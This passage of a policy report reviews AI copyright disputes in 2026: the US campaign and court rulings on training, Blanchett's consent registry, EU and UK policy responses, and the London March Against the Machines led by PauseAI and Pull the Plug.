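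The American campaigners pointed out that some developers had already agreed licences with copyright owners, and demanded that the rest do the same. Despite their slogan, they did not ask for a ban on generative AI. They also wanted creators to keep the right to opt out of training altogether. This seems to have meant the right to refuse a licence, unlike the opt-out that British campaigners had spent a year fighting. Under that proposal, known as option 3, developers could have trained on copyrighted work unless its owner objected.

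The campaign also appealed to people who worry more about American technology than about American art. It argued that AI models need a steady supply of new human work, and that if artists can no longer afford to produce it, developers will have to train on AI slop (low-quality AI-generated material published in bulk) and their models will deteriorate. This is one of the campaign's weaker arguments, because developers can keep using the human work they have already copied. It also fits badly with the warning that AI will replace artists, since deteriorating models would be less able to compete with them.

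### The Human Artistry Campaign

The organiser was the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance that the American record industry started and other media and entertainment groups joined. Its members include unions such as the American Federation of Musicians and SAG-AFTRA, which represents screen actors, and trade bodies such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies. Britain's Creative Rights in AI Coalition also includes both unions and trade bodies.

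The campaign said that "Big Tech is trying to change the law" so it could keep taking artists' work. The dispute had begun a year earlier, when Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in Washington that they risked falling behind Chinese rivals unless they were allowed to train their models on copyrighted work. More than 400 artists, including Blanchett, replied with an open letter to the White House, according to AFP's *Save Hollywood from AI, stars tell Trump* (2025).

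The Trump administration largely took the developers' side. In March 2026, two months after the campaign's launch, the White House published recommendations to Congress which stated that training on copyrighted material does not in itself break copyright law. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) summarised the rest of the recommendations, which were that Congress should consider helping owners to license their work, perhaps collectively, but that the legislation should not address when a developer needs a licence. Developers would therefore have little reason to pay artists, even though artists would have a way to negotiate.

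The same recommendations were more favourable to actors, as they called for federal protection against unauthorised digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's voice, face or performance.

### Who gets paid for a licence

A record company that owns a singer's recordings can often license them to an AI developer without including the singer in the negotiations. The singer's share then depends on a contract that may predate generative AI. A session guitarist who accepted a single fee for the recording may get nothing.

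By January 2026, groups of music creators around the world were already criticising the major record companies for revealing so little about their deals with AI music companies, including the song generators Udio and Suno. Without the terms, a musician can't tell whether the label received a lump sum for past training or a continuing share of revenue, or how much of it should reach the people on the recordings. Complete Music Update noted that these criticisms were not part of "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Including them would have been difficult for an alliance that the record industry had started.

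The demand for a right to opt out has the same weakness. If a label can license its whole catalogue, the label also decides whether to opt out, unless the singer's contract says otherwise. The campaign asked for this right on behalf of "creators", but many of them would first have to get it from companies that support the campaign.

Similar questions arise in journalism. More than 20 publications, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast and News Corp, have formed partnerships with OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The news site Axios disclosed in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) that it also has a content licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, focused mostly on expanding Axios' local coverage. More local coverage could mean more work for reporters, but it doesn't necessarily pay the people who wrote the articles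 that OpenAI can now use.

People with small catalogues may never be offered a licensing deal. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from a European policy organisation, notes that these deals tend to be between the largest AI developers and the largest rights holders. It proposes a collective payment tied to model training instead. The illustrator in Leeds, with her 300 drawings, would probably have a better chance of being paid under such a scheme than by waiting for a developer to contact her.

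The US Department of Justice argued against compulsory payment, saying that licence fees would go disproportionately to old media companies and that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them. The first point matches what creators' own groups say about existing deals, but it could equally support the minimum terms for creators that the British organisations had asked for in their CLEAR framework.

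### The California rulings and the Anthropic settlement

The campaign described unlicensed training as theft, but the two most prominent American rulings on generative AI had gone against creators. American judges weigh four factors when deciding whether copying is fair use: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. In the AI cases, purpose and market effect have mattered most.

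On 23 June 2025, Judge Alsup in California held, in a case brought by book authors, that Anthropic's training of its AI model Claude was fair use. He called the training "transformative—spectacularly so", meaning that it used the books for a new purpose instead of replacing them. Two days later Judge Chhabria, in the same federal district, ruled for Meta in another case brought by authors. He also considered training highly transformative, but set out an argument that might have defeated Meta.

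Chhabria described a problem he called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels, for example, could produce thousands of new ones that copy no sentences from existing books but together take so many readers that human novelists stop writing. He thought that this should count as harm to the market, and that developers would therefore "generally need to pay copyright holders". The authors who sued lost partly because they had barely raised the point.

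His market dilution theory would bring copyright law much closer to what illustrators and photographers complain about. A court could consider competition from imitations of an artist's style when deciding whether the training itself was lawful. However, no earlier fair use case had been decided on the basis of this kind of harm, as Chhabria seems to have accepted.

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee three weeks later, Lee (2025) agreed with both judges that training is highly transformative, but said that people disagreed sharply on the wider question and that federal judges now did too.

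Alsup's ruling on training left unresolved a separate complaint about Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate websites. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle it, or about $3,000 for each of an estimated 500,000 books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff, signed the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" statement.

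Anthropic's settlement was large enough to make other developers careful about pirated books. In October 2025 two professors brought a similar claim against Apple, IPWatchdog reported. But the settlement was for piracy, and it did not establish that a developer needs a licence to train on books it has bought. The campaign wanted a continuing market in training licences, which a single payment for pirated copies does not create.

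### The ROSS ruling and the cases against OpenAI

Copyright owners won a clearer victory on 29 September 2026, when the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a rival search tool. TechSpot reported that a trial judge had already rejected ROSS's fair use defence, citing the direct threat to Westlaw. The appeals court agreed that the copying was not fair use but, according to The Rio Times, distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The ruling therefore leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

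The ruling should most help copyright owners who can show that an AI product competes directly with the work it was trained on. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, says it is in that position. Other newspapers, the publisher Ziff Davis and several authors have brought related claims. On 4 September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, to decide the main issues without a full trial.

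The Times argued that the companies had copied its journalism to build commercial substitutes for it. It said the California rulings did not apply, because the authors in those cases had not shown that AI outputs competed with their books. OpenAI cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace Times articles, and pointed out that nobody owns the facts in a news report.

Evidence of market harm is therefore very important to the newspaper's case, but the claimants have lost some of it. OpenAI says they withdrew a key study in October after the company complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. Axios expected Stein to decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027. The combined cases were still pending in November.

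### The argument over fair use

OpenAI calls training a "non-expressive" use because the model analyses patterns in the text and is not meant to present the text to readers. It also says that more than a billion people use its models each week, and that fair use makes benefits such as faster medical research possible. On this view, a newspaper that demands payment for training is asking for a share of benefits that extend well beyond journalism.

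On 1 September the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler described as apparently the first direct federal intervention in the cases over AI training. The department mainly argued that judges should consider training separately from what a model later produces. It said that copying an article into a training set doesn't show it to the public, so the copy can't replace the article. If a model later reproduces the text, a court can judge that output separately. If the model writes something different on the same subject, the department argued, the newspaper faces ordinary competition, which copyright does not prevent.

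The department argued against the market dilution theory by citing the American writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. By Chhabria's logic, the department said, she would have owed Hemingway something whenever she published.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to own a style. It is less convincing about scale, because a model can write for millions of customers at once, while Didion became just one more writer in the market. Chhabria was concerned that models could flood the market with competing books, which no apprentice writer could do. The US Department of Justice answered that elected representatives should decide whether to rewrite copyright principles for a new technology.

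Separating training from output is also harder to defend commercially than legally, because developers copy millions of articles to sell what the trained model can do. The US Copyright Office had appeared to endorse a theory like Chhabria's in May 2025, but the Justice Department told the court that the office's view deserved no deference.

The department said that writers with little money could use AI to make an image for an article that "otherwise might require a photographer or license". It presented this as a benefit to small publishers competing with large ones, but a photographer would lose a commission.

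In *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, Durkin Richer (2026) reports that the New York Times accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against American creators. The newspaper's spokesman said that AI and creators could both thrive if the companies paid fairly. The Authors Guild focused more on competition, objecting that AI takes years of an author's work without permission and then competes with that author.

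American rulings do not bind British courts, but a win for OpenAI would give developers another reason to train in the United States, outside British copyright law.

### Cate Blanchett's registry

Blanchett had signed both the 2025 letter and the January statement. In May 2026 she and three co-founders launched RSL Media, a non-profit, with support from Meryl Streep, George Clooney, Tom Hanks and other film figures (RSL Media, 2026). On 23 June she went to the European Parliament in Brussels with the director Steven Soderbergh to open RSL Media's first public service, the Human Consent Registry.

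The registry is free and open to anyone. A person verifies their identity and chooses one of three settings for how AI systems may use their name, face, voice, movements and other personal attributes. Green permits use, yellow permits it on conditions such as payment, and red forbids it. The registry turns the choice into a signal that software can read, so an AI company can check it before using someone's likeness. People can direct requests to their agent or union if they have one, according to RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026). RSL Media planned to add creative works, fictional characters and trademarks.

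In Brussels, Blanchett mainly addressed imitation, whereas the January campaign had concentrated on training. But the registry does not create the kind of personality right that the British organisations wanted. Creatives Unite pointed out in *Cate Blanchett Brings the Fight Against AI Cloning to The European Parliament* (2026) that it has no legal weight and depends on AI companies choosing to consult it. Soderbergh presented this as an advantage, calling it "a persuasive mechanism to do the right thing" (quoted in Montero Lopez, *Consenting adults*, 2026).

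A registry entry applies wherever a person's likeness appears, unlike a notice on a website. If a user asks for a video of Tom Hanks, the AI company can look up his name before producing it. Searching billions of training photographs for the faces of everyone who has registered would be far harder. It is also unclear what a company should assume about people who have never heard of the registry. If it assumes they consent, the registry is another opt-out system.

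Blanchett accepted that the registry would not solve every problem immediately. She suggested that it could later support binding laws by giving regulators evidence that a company had ignored someone's refusal, according to Henning in *Cate Blanchett launches AI 'consent' tool in Parliament*. This may be the registry's most useful function, because a company could hardly claim not to know about a refusal listed in a public database it was supposed to check.

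Film-makers in Brussels had differing views on AI. At another event in the Parliament, the director Darren Aronofsky explained how his AI studio, Primordial Soup, was using the technology to tell stories. He found the images "incredible" but lacking in emotion, and wanted to make the models better at storytelling, according to eNCA's *Hollywood powerhouses bring AI fight to Europe*.

### How the European institutions responded

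Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, hosted the launch and praised the registry. Sabine Verheyen, a senior figure in the Parliament, said creators needed strong mechanisms to keep control of their image and voice. Some technology representatives at the event worried that such projects would put European companies at a disadvantage.

The Parliament had already passed a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March, with 460 votes in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026). The resolution cannot change the law by itself, but its demands went well beyond a voluntary registry and further than those of the American campaign.

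The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) called for EU copyright law to apply to every model offered in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, and for a ban on models that did not comply. That would address the weakness that ended Getty's training claim in Britain. Developers would also have to list each copyrighted work they had used. If they failed to, a court would presume they had used the claimant's work unless they proved otherwise. This would help an illustrator who cannot inspect a company's training data.

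The resolution supported voluntary collective licensing and asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to look for a way to pay owners for past use. It rejected a flat-fee licence to train on everything and described existing opt-outs as often impractical. The criticism of opt-outs was awkward for supporters of Britain's option 3, because the EU already had a broadly similar exception.

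The European Commission was more cautious. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) promised to explore new measures on licensing, enforcement and protection for performers, but did not commit to a law. The Commission was finishing a study of an official opt-out registry that would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work from its content. In principle, the registry could identify the Leeds illustrator's drawings on a bookshop's website as well as on her own.

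The Commission defended the transparency summaries that the AI Act already requires. They list the top 10 per cent of web domains from which a developer has scraped material, with a lower threshold for small companies. An artist's personal website is unlikely to be on that list, so she may not learn from the summary whether the developer copied her work. The Commission said it would consider whether copyright owners needed more information.

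There is little sign that Blanchett's visit changed the Commission's plans. The Commission's call for evidence on copyright reform ran from 13 May to 25 June, according to Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon* (2026), and she arrived two days before it closed. The Commission's reply to the Parliament is dated July but refers to early June as still in the future, so officials had probably drafted it before the launch.

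Eight EU member states asked for a review of copyright law in May. In September, the Commission opened a more detailed consultation covering AI among other copyright questions, as The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported. By November, Germany and ten other countries were urging new rules, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

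Oscar Guinea argued against compulsory licensing in Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy* (2026). He accepted that artists were losing work, but thought governments should respond with employment policy and, where justified, support for the arts. He believed that restricting the material AI learns from would slow the whole economy and hurt small European companies most, because the largest American ones can afford licence fees and lawyers. He calculated that a 1 per cent fall in output across five other industries, including finance and cars, would cancel out a 9 per cent rise in the creative industries. The arithmetic is sound, but he gave no evidence that licensing would cause a fall of that size. His point about employment is harder to answer, because licensing artists' existing work would not replace the commissions they lose in future.

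On 1 December, members of the European Parliament adopted another recommendation, by 21 votes with three abstentions, asking the Commission to put human creativity first in its AI strategy for the cultural sector (Schlinger, *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*, 2026). MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reported that the Commission may propose targeted legislation in early 2027. The Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text.

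## February 2026: the London march and the groups behind it

On Saturday 28 February 2026, a few hundred people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google in what the organisers called the March Against the Machines. The route ran through King's Cross, where five creators' organisations had launched *Brave New World?* a month earlier. Those organisations wanted AI companies to ask permission and pay, while the march's organisers wanted to slow the technology down or put it under public control. Copyright was only one of the marchers' complaints.

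Two groups did most of the organising. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants to halt work on the most powerful AI systems because it fears they could wipe out humanity. Pull the Plug, a new British group, is mainly concerned with harm that AI is already doing.

### From OpenAI's office to a church hall

The marchers set off from OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road. In a hostile article for The Spectator, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026) described them walking down a bus lane, halting three lanes of traffic near Euston Road and trapping an ambulance for a few minutes. Security guards lined up outside Meta, but probably few others noticed the march. One marcher, sayyesdono, wrote in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* of feeling "a bit daft" walking past offices that were closed for the weekend.

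The speakers raised very different concerns. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. Irina Tavera of PauseAI warned about autonomous weapons. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, spoke about electricity. Real Media reported that developers had requested a total of 50 gigawatts for about 140 planned British data centres, while demand across the whole country peaked at 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of that February. Developers probably won't build all of them, but the comparison helps explain why so many marchers brought up data centres.

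The day ended in a church hall in Bloomsbury, with free hot food and an assembly run by Assemble, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies. People discussed their fears about AI in small groups.

### How many people marched

Published figures for turnout at the march range from 100 to "thousands". The figure of "thousands" comes from a volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026), published by the small news site Intelligibberish, says that up to 500 people marched. PauseAI gave its own figure in a press release that day (PauseAI, 2026).

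| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | The rally before the march |
| Real Media | "around a couple of hundred" | The march |
| sayyesdono | "a few hundred" | The march |
| Transformer | About 300 | The peak |
| PauseAI | "More than 300" | The march |
| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly |
| Intelligibberish | Up to 500 | The march |
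| Extinction Rebellion UK | "thousands" | The march |

About 300 is the best-supported estimate of the number of marchers. PauseAI had an incentive to publish a high number but claimed only "more than 300", which is close to Transformer's estimate. Evans's figure of 100 could also be right, because people often join a march after the opening speeches. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 looks a little high even for the whole day. Real Media saw only dozens of people at the assembly, so for 500 to be right, perhaps 200 people besides the marchers would have had to come and go during the afternoon. Intelligibberish seems to have mistaken the 500 for the number of marchers. Nothing supports "thousands", which neither organiser claimed.

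PauseAI called the march the largest protest ever "focused specifically on AI". That is plausible, but it depends on the word "specifically", because far more people picketed in the Hollywood strikes of 2023, which were partly about AI. The march drew three hundred people, up from a few dozen at PauseAI's protest the previous summer. It was still small by the standards of the creators' campaigns, since more than three times as many musicians had put their names to the silent album in 2025.

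### Pull the Plug and citizens' assemblies

Pull the Plug started at the end of 2025. Transformer reported that its founders were Harry Atkinson, who used to edit stories for films, and Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped to start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull The Plug's *About Us* lists five team members by first name only, including a writer and editor, a musician, and someone who is trying to start a small press. So people from the creative industries helped to build the group, though it doesn't represent them as Equity represents actors.

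Pull The Plug is open to anyone, whatever their job. In *March Against The Machines*, its sign-up form for February, the group appealed to "young people, workers, parents, campaigners" and anyone else who thought something was going wrong. It also campaigns in universities, supports local opposition to data centres and makes videos, part of the online activity that IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) described in June. For a second march in December, the group used its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* to ask people to choose a bloc, with options including climate, anti-racist, trade union and student. Artists and writers had no bloc of their own, although volunteers could offer to help with art, music or film.

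Pull the Plug, which says it is not against AI despite its name, wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery to reflect the population, hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. Ireland and France have held well-known ones, but their governments remained free to ignore the results.

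Making an assembly binding would be hard in Britain. Ministers could promise to bring in whatever law it recommended, but MPs and peers could still amend or reject the bill. Transformer pointed out that earlier movements had also asked for citizens' assemblies on subjects including climate and economics, and had rarely made much progress. If the government refuses, Pull the Plug says it will set up an assembly itself, which could embarrass ministers but not bind them. By December the group was inviting marchers to discuss the results of what its *Let People Control AI* called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

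A binding assembly would carry some risk for creators. *Brave New World?* demands "consent first", which would let each artist refuse to have their work used for training, even if most other people wanted training to be free. An assembly could vote to let developers train without consent, and few of its members would draw or write for a living. They would probably start out sympathetic, since Real Media cited a representative survey in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains and speed. But someone can agree with that and still not think developers should pay artists for the work they train on.

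Everyone at the gathering in the church hall had chosen to come to a protest about AI, so it was not a citizens' assembly in this sense.

### PauseAI and the "pause in principle"

PauseAI's demand was narrower and aimed at companies. On its event page, it asked the chief executive of every AI company to state publicly that they supported "a pause in principle", meaning they would stop if every other developer stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that all companies and countries complied. The group hoped these statements would lead to an international treaty.

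Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already told a reporter he would support a pause on those terms. PauseAI's next targets were the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The condition exists because each company fears that a less careful rival will overtake it if it stops alone. A chief executive can therefore make the promise without giving up any advantage. This makes the promise easier to win but less valuable, since no company has to act until all of them agree. DeepMind has kept developing new models since Hassabis gave his answer.

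A pause would also do little about the losses reported in the creators' surveys. It would stop companies from building more powerful models, but the image generators that already compete with illustrators would stay on sale, and nobody would be paid for the pictures used to train them. Licensing rules would make training more expensive but wouldn't stop a rich company from building a dangerous system. The coalition didn't try to merge its demands. Its joint statement called for binding citizens' assemblies and for a global pause on frontier research, meaning work on the most advanced models, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). PauseAI advertised the event under two titles, "March Against the Machines" and "AI Safety March".

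### The other groups

Mad Youth Organise, which campaigns on young people's mental health, joined the march and called for a tax on big technology companies to fund mental health programmes. Richard Morrison had wanted the money from a similar tax to go to the creative industries.

Extinction Rebellion's part in February seems to have been informal. PauseAI did not list it as a member of the coalition, but Lurken had helped to found it, and the volunteer who counted "thousands" was there for its media team. She wrote that the march fitted the group's three demands to tell the truth, act now and decide together. The last already meant citizens' assemblies, so Pull the Plug's main demand is close to a climate demand applied to AI. The environmental charity Global Action Plan also supported the march and coordinated protests against data centres around the country that weekend.

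### Creative workers in the crowd

Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", and said AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". Her friend worried that artists might one day no longer have to make anything. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, a creative worker herself, also mentioned artists and writers who feared for their livelihoods.

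A musician called Andy suggested a licensing scheme in which the authorities would allow only legitimate uses of AI. The licences that the creators' organisations had in mind, described in *Brave New World?*, would instead control what developers put into a model. A song generator trained entirely on licensed music would comply with those licences but might well be refused under Andy's scheme.

These grievances came mostly from the crowd, although outside Meta the host asked whether people trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs. Transformer, Real Media and Evans described no speeches about copyright. The organisers named no creators' union or association among their partners, though individual members may well have marched.

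The unions had good reasons to stay away. They were asking MPs for specific changes to the law, and the government's reports on copyright were due by 18 March. Appearing under a banner about human extinction would have tied them to a demand they had never made and given ministers an easy way to dismiss them. Some of their members also use AI in their work.

### The case for marching together

Campaigners against AI tend to worry either about catastrophe or about harm it is already causing, and each camp has often seen the other as a distraction. Lurken told Transformer there were "good points on both sides" and that campaigners could talk about both AI's present effects and less likely but very serious dangers. She thought the two camps would have to unite to have any impact.

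Maxime Fournes, who worked in the AI industry for twelve years before running PauseAI's global organisation, said outside DeepMind that the marchers disagreed about a great deal but had all concluded that AI development should slow down. He argued that agreement among such different people was a reason to listen.

The turnout gives this some support. Several marchers told Transformer they hadn't been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had dominated AI news that week, so the organisers had reached well beyond the people who usually follow AI. Marchers concerned about different harms were also protesting against the same companies.

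A broad coalition can also put people off. In July the novelist Robin Sloan joined a march in San Francisco whose demand was almost identical to PauseAI's. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) praised the demand for its precision and said he wouldn't have joined a march about the vaguer idea that AI is bad.

### Do warnings of catastrophe advertise AI?

The blogger sayyesdono objected that the coalition's speeches sounded like "AI hype", because anyone who warns that AI might end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. The blogger thought this message was the worst possible basis for a popular movement and had little to do with how most people encounter AI. Even so, the mixed crowd seemed to the blogger to show a real desire for resistance.

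By October, Pull the Plug's content lead, Jones, was making much the same complaint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) called such warnings "criti-hype", criticism that promotes the thing it criticises, and suggested that they could draw attention away from everyday harms such as copyright theft. A PauseAI volunteer, by contrast, helped to organise an emergency protest in response to Coxon's warning, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

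Others shared Jones's suspicion. In the Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that talk of extinction can help sell the technology. Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026) quotes a report in The Verge that entertainment labour groups had urged the public in September to stay focused on what was already happening.

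Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain, had given his answer on the day of the march, saying there was a scientific consensus that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic and that this was "not hyperbole". "Consensus" is too strong, because researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But the advertising argument doesn't show that the warnings are false, because a company can profit from a frightening claim that is true. Coxon had also just left the company whose product he was supposedly promoting, and PauseAI's demand, if met, would stop these companies from building their next products.

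Jones accepted that rogue AI systems could help build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. He mostly objected to vague predictions and to journalists who repeat them.

The objection is stronger as a point about tactics, and it applies to creators as well. The photographers' survey is evidence of harm, but a magazine editor can also learn from it that other clients have found AI pictures good enough.

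At the end of the year the two groups held separate events. PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, which it described as its largest yet (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). On 5 December Pull the Plug led its second March Against the Machines from the BBC's Broadcasting House to Downing Street, this time with Extinction Rebellion as a co-organiser. Hundreds came, including 35 people who travelled by coach from north Devon to oppose a planned data centre (Royle, 2026, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*). Pull the Plug's publicity for the march listed "the theft of copyright" first among the harms AI had done.

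## March 2026: the British government drops its opt-out plan

While PauseAI and Pull the Plug were marching, the creators' unions were waiting for two reports that Parliament had demanded from ministers the previous summer, due by 18 March 2026. In the twelve days before the deadline, a House of Lords committee largely took the creators' side, and about 10,000 authors published a book containing only their names. The government then dropped its plan to let AI companies train on copyright works unless the owner objected, but did not choose a replacement.

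### The Lords committee

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) on 6 March. The thirteen-member committee, chaired by Labour's Baroness Keeley, had heard 21 witnesses, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026).

The Communications and Digital Committee's central finding was that British copyright law is not out of date. Peers blamed AI companies for using protected works without licences and disclosing too little about that use, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). They wanted ministers to rule out a commercial data mining exception with an opt-out, and to legally require developers to disclose their training data. Mishcon de Reya noted that the disclosure would have to go further than the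 EU's high-level summaries.

The committee also asked for protection against unauthorised digital replicas and against harmful outputs "in the style of" a creator, according to Taylor Wessing's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report on AI, copyright* (2026). The request about style is slightly at odds with the finding that the law is not outdated, because copyright does not protect style.

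Peers thought it would be a "poor bet" to change copyright in ways that could undermine the creative industries, and they questioned technology companies' claims for a new exception, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse*. They wanted Britain to become a centre for AI trained on licensed work. The alternative, quoted in Broadcast's *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee calls for a number*, was a "drift" towards accepting unlicensed use by "opaque US-based AI models". Becoming such a centre would be difficult because developers need a reason to buy British licences, and most of them train abroad.

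During the inquiry, a member of the Lords committee had asked Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, to follow Australia's government and rule out a broad exception, according to a UK Parliament transcript. A Lords committee can question ministers and make recommendations, which the government can reject.

### An empty book

On 10 March, visitors to the London Book Fair could pick up free copies of *Don't Steal This Book*, which contained only a list of its authors. Ed Newton-Rex, who had organised the silent album a year earlier, also organised the book, and its contributors included Kazuo Ishiguro, Philippa Gregory and Alan Moore, according to the downthetubes article *Don't Steal This Book*.

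The back cover stated that the government "must not legalise book theft to benefit AI companies" (Mouriquand, 2026, *Don't Steal This Book*). The album's track titles had spelled out the same demand about music. The back cover also carried a warning of "empty pages, writers without pay, and readers deprived of the next book" (Lovelace, *Ten thousand authors protest AI theft with publication of empty book*).

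The Labour MP Vaz (2026) wrote in *Don't Steal This Book* that the Publishers Association promoted the campaign at its stand. Publishers and authors could easily agree on this slogan, although many publishers were already licensing the work that authors wanted to protect. The Independent Publishers' Guild had said in its response to the government's consultation that 39 per cent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so.

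Opinion inside the fair was more divided. Keith Riegert, who runs an American publishing group, told a panel that "anyone who isn't AI literate is probably unemployable". Publishers Weekly's *LBF 2026 a buzzy and busy fair* (2026) called this the fair's most divisive moment. Riegert said afterwards that the harm AI might do to people terrified him and that he was trying to get people to prepare.

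### The consultation results

The government's two reports ran to 125 and 52 pages, according to Berry and Huang of the law firm Linklaters. The longer report gave the results of the consultation on the four options.

The UK Government had received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through an online survey and 1,410 by email. Eighty-one per cent supported option 1, which would require a licence in every case, and 10 per cent chose option 0, the existing law. Only 3 per cent, roughly 350 respondents, backed the government's own option 3, the exception with an opt-out. Even fewer backed option 2, an exception without an opt-out.

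The difference between options 0 and 1 was smaller than it appears, because many supporters of option 1 thought copyright law was already strict enough and mainly wanted disclosure rules to help them enforce it. More than 90 per cent of respondents agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material. Technology companies also supported transparency in principle but wanted to decide for themselves how much detail to give.

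Officials counted each template letter as a separate response and said only that these letters made up a "significant proportion" of the total. Template letters can't explain the whole result, because they would have to make up about 94 per cent of all responses before supporters of option 3 were even half of the rest. But most respondents came from the creative industries, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion.

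### What the government decided

Kendall announced on 18 March that the government "no longer has a preferred option" (Paterson, 2026, *AI copyright opt-out scrapped as UK Government seeks more time for reform*). This was weaker than the promise the Lords committee had wanted, because a later minister could still return to the opt-out. The government also declined to pursue option 2 "at this time".

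The government did not adopt option 1 either. It would have made developers who train abroad follow British copyright rules before offering their models in Britain, and ministers feared that some developers would withdraw their products. So the existing law stayed in place by default, although only a tenth of respondents had chosen it.

| Subject | Position on 18 March 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
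| Exceptions for AI training | No preferred option | Gather evidence, including on narrower exceptions |
| Models trained abroad | No change to copyright law | Watch the Getty appeal and foreign cases |
| Input transparency | No legal duty to disclose | Develop best practice with industry and other experts |
| Creators' control of work online | No new rules on technical tools | Publish a review of the available mechanisms |
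| Labelling of AI output | No legal duty to label | Set up a taskforce, with an interim report in autumn 2026 |
| Licensing | No intervention in the market | Launch a pilot marketplace for cultural material by summer 2026 |
| Enforcement | No new regulator | Look for ways to reduce the barriers owners face |
| Computer-generated works | Proposal to remove protection | Monitor whether anyone relies on it |
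| Digital replicas | Possible new right | Open a consultation in summer 2026 |

Kendall gave the dates for labelling and digital replicas, and promised the review of creators' control, in a statement to the UK Parliament (republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government's fourth priority was support for independent creative organisations, according to Reuters' *UK to examine labelling AI content among wider copyright reforms* (2026).

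The most popular alternative among respondents was an exception limited to certain uses, such as scientific research or detecting harmful material online. The government thought it could word such an exception so that nobody could use it to copy songs for a model that generates competing music. The boundary of the existing research exception is unclear, and RELX, a publisher and data company, suggested guidance stating that anyone who commercialises a model trained under it must first license the works. Without a similar condition, a narrow exception could allow much of the unlicensed training that would have been permitted under the plan creators had just defeated.

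**Transparency and enforcement.** The government agreed that disclosure helps copyright owners assert their rights, but offered only to develop voluntary good practice, which might inform a later law. It also decided not to make any existing regulator responsible for AI and copyright. An individual artist can already use a small claims procedure for cases worth up to £10,000 without a lawyer, but she would still have to prove that the company copied her work in Britain.

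The government decided not to legislate on licensing, as most of the large industry bodies had asked. UK Music and the collecting society PRS for Music both said legislation was unnecessary. Creators' groups had more reason to want help. Researchers at the University of Glasgow had counted 14 publicly announced AI deals in 2024 involving British-owned content companies, all of them in news or academic publishing. HarperCollins reportedly offered $5,000 per book for AI training, split equally between author and publisher, which authors could accept or refuse. The Council of Music Makers wanted every creator to have the same choice, and warned against treating "generic terms in old agreements" as consent.

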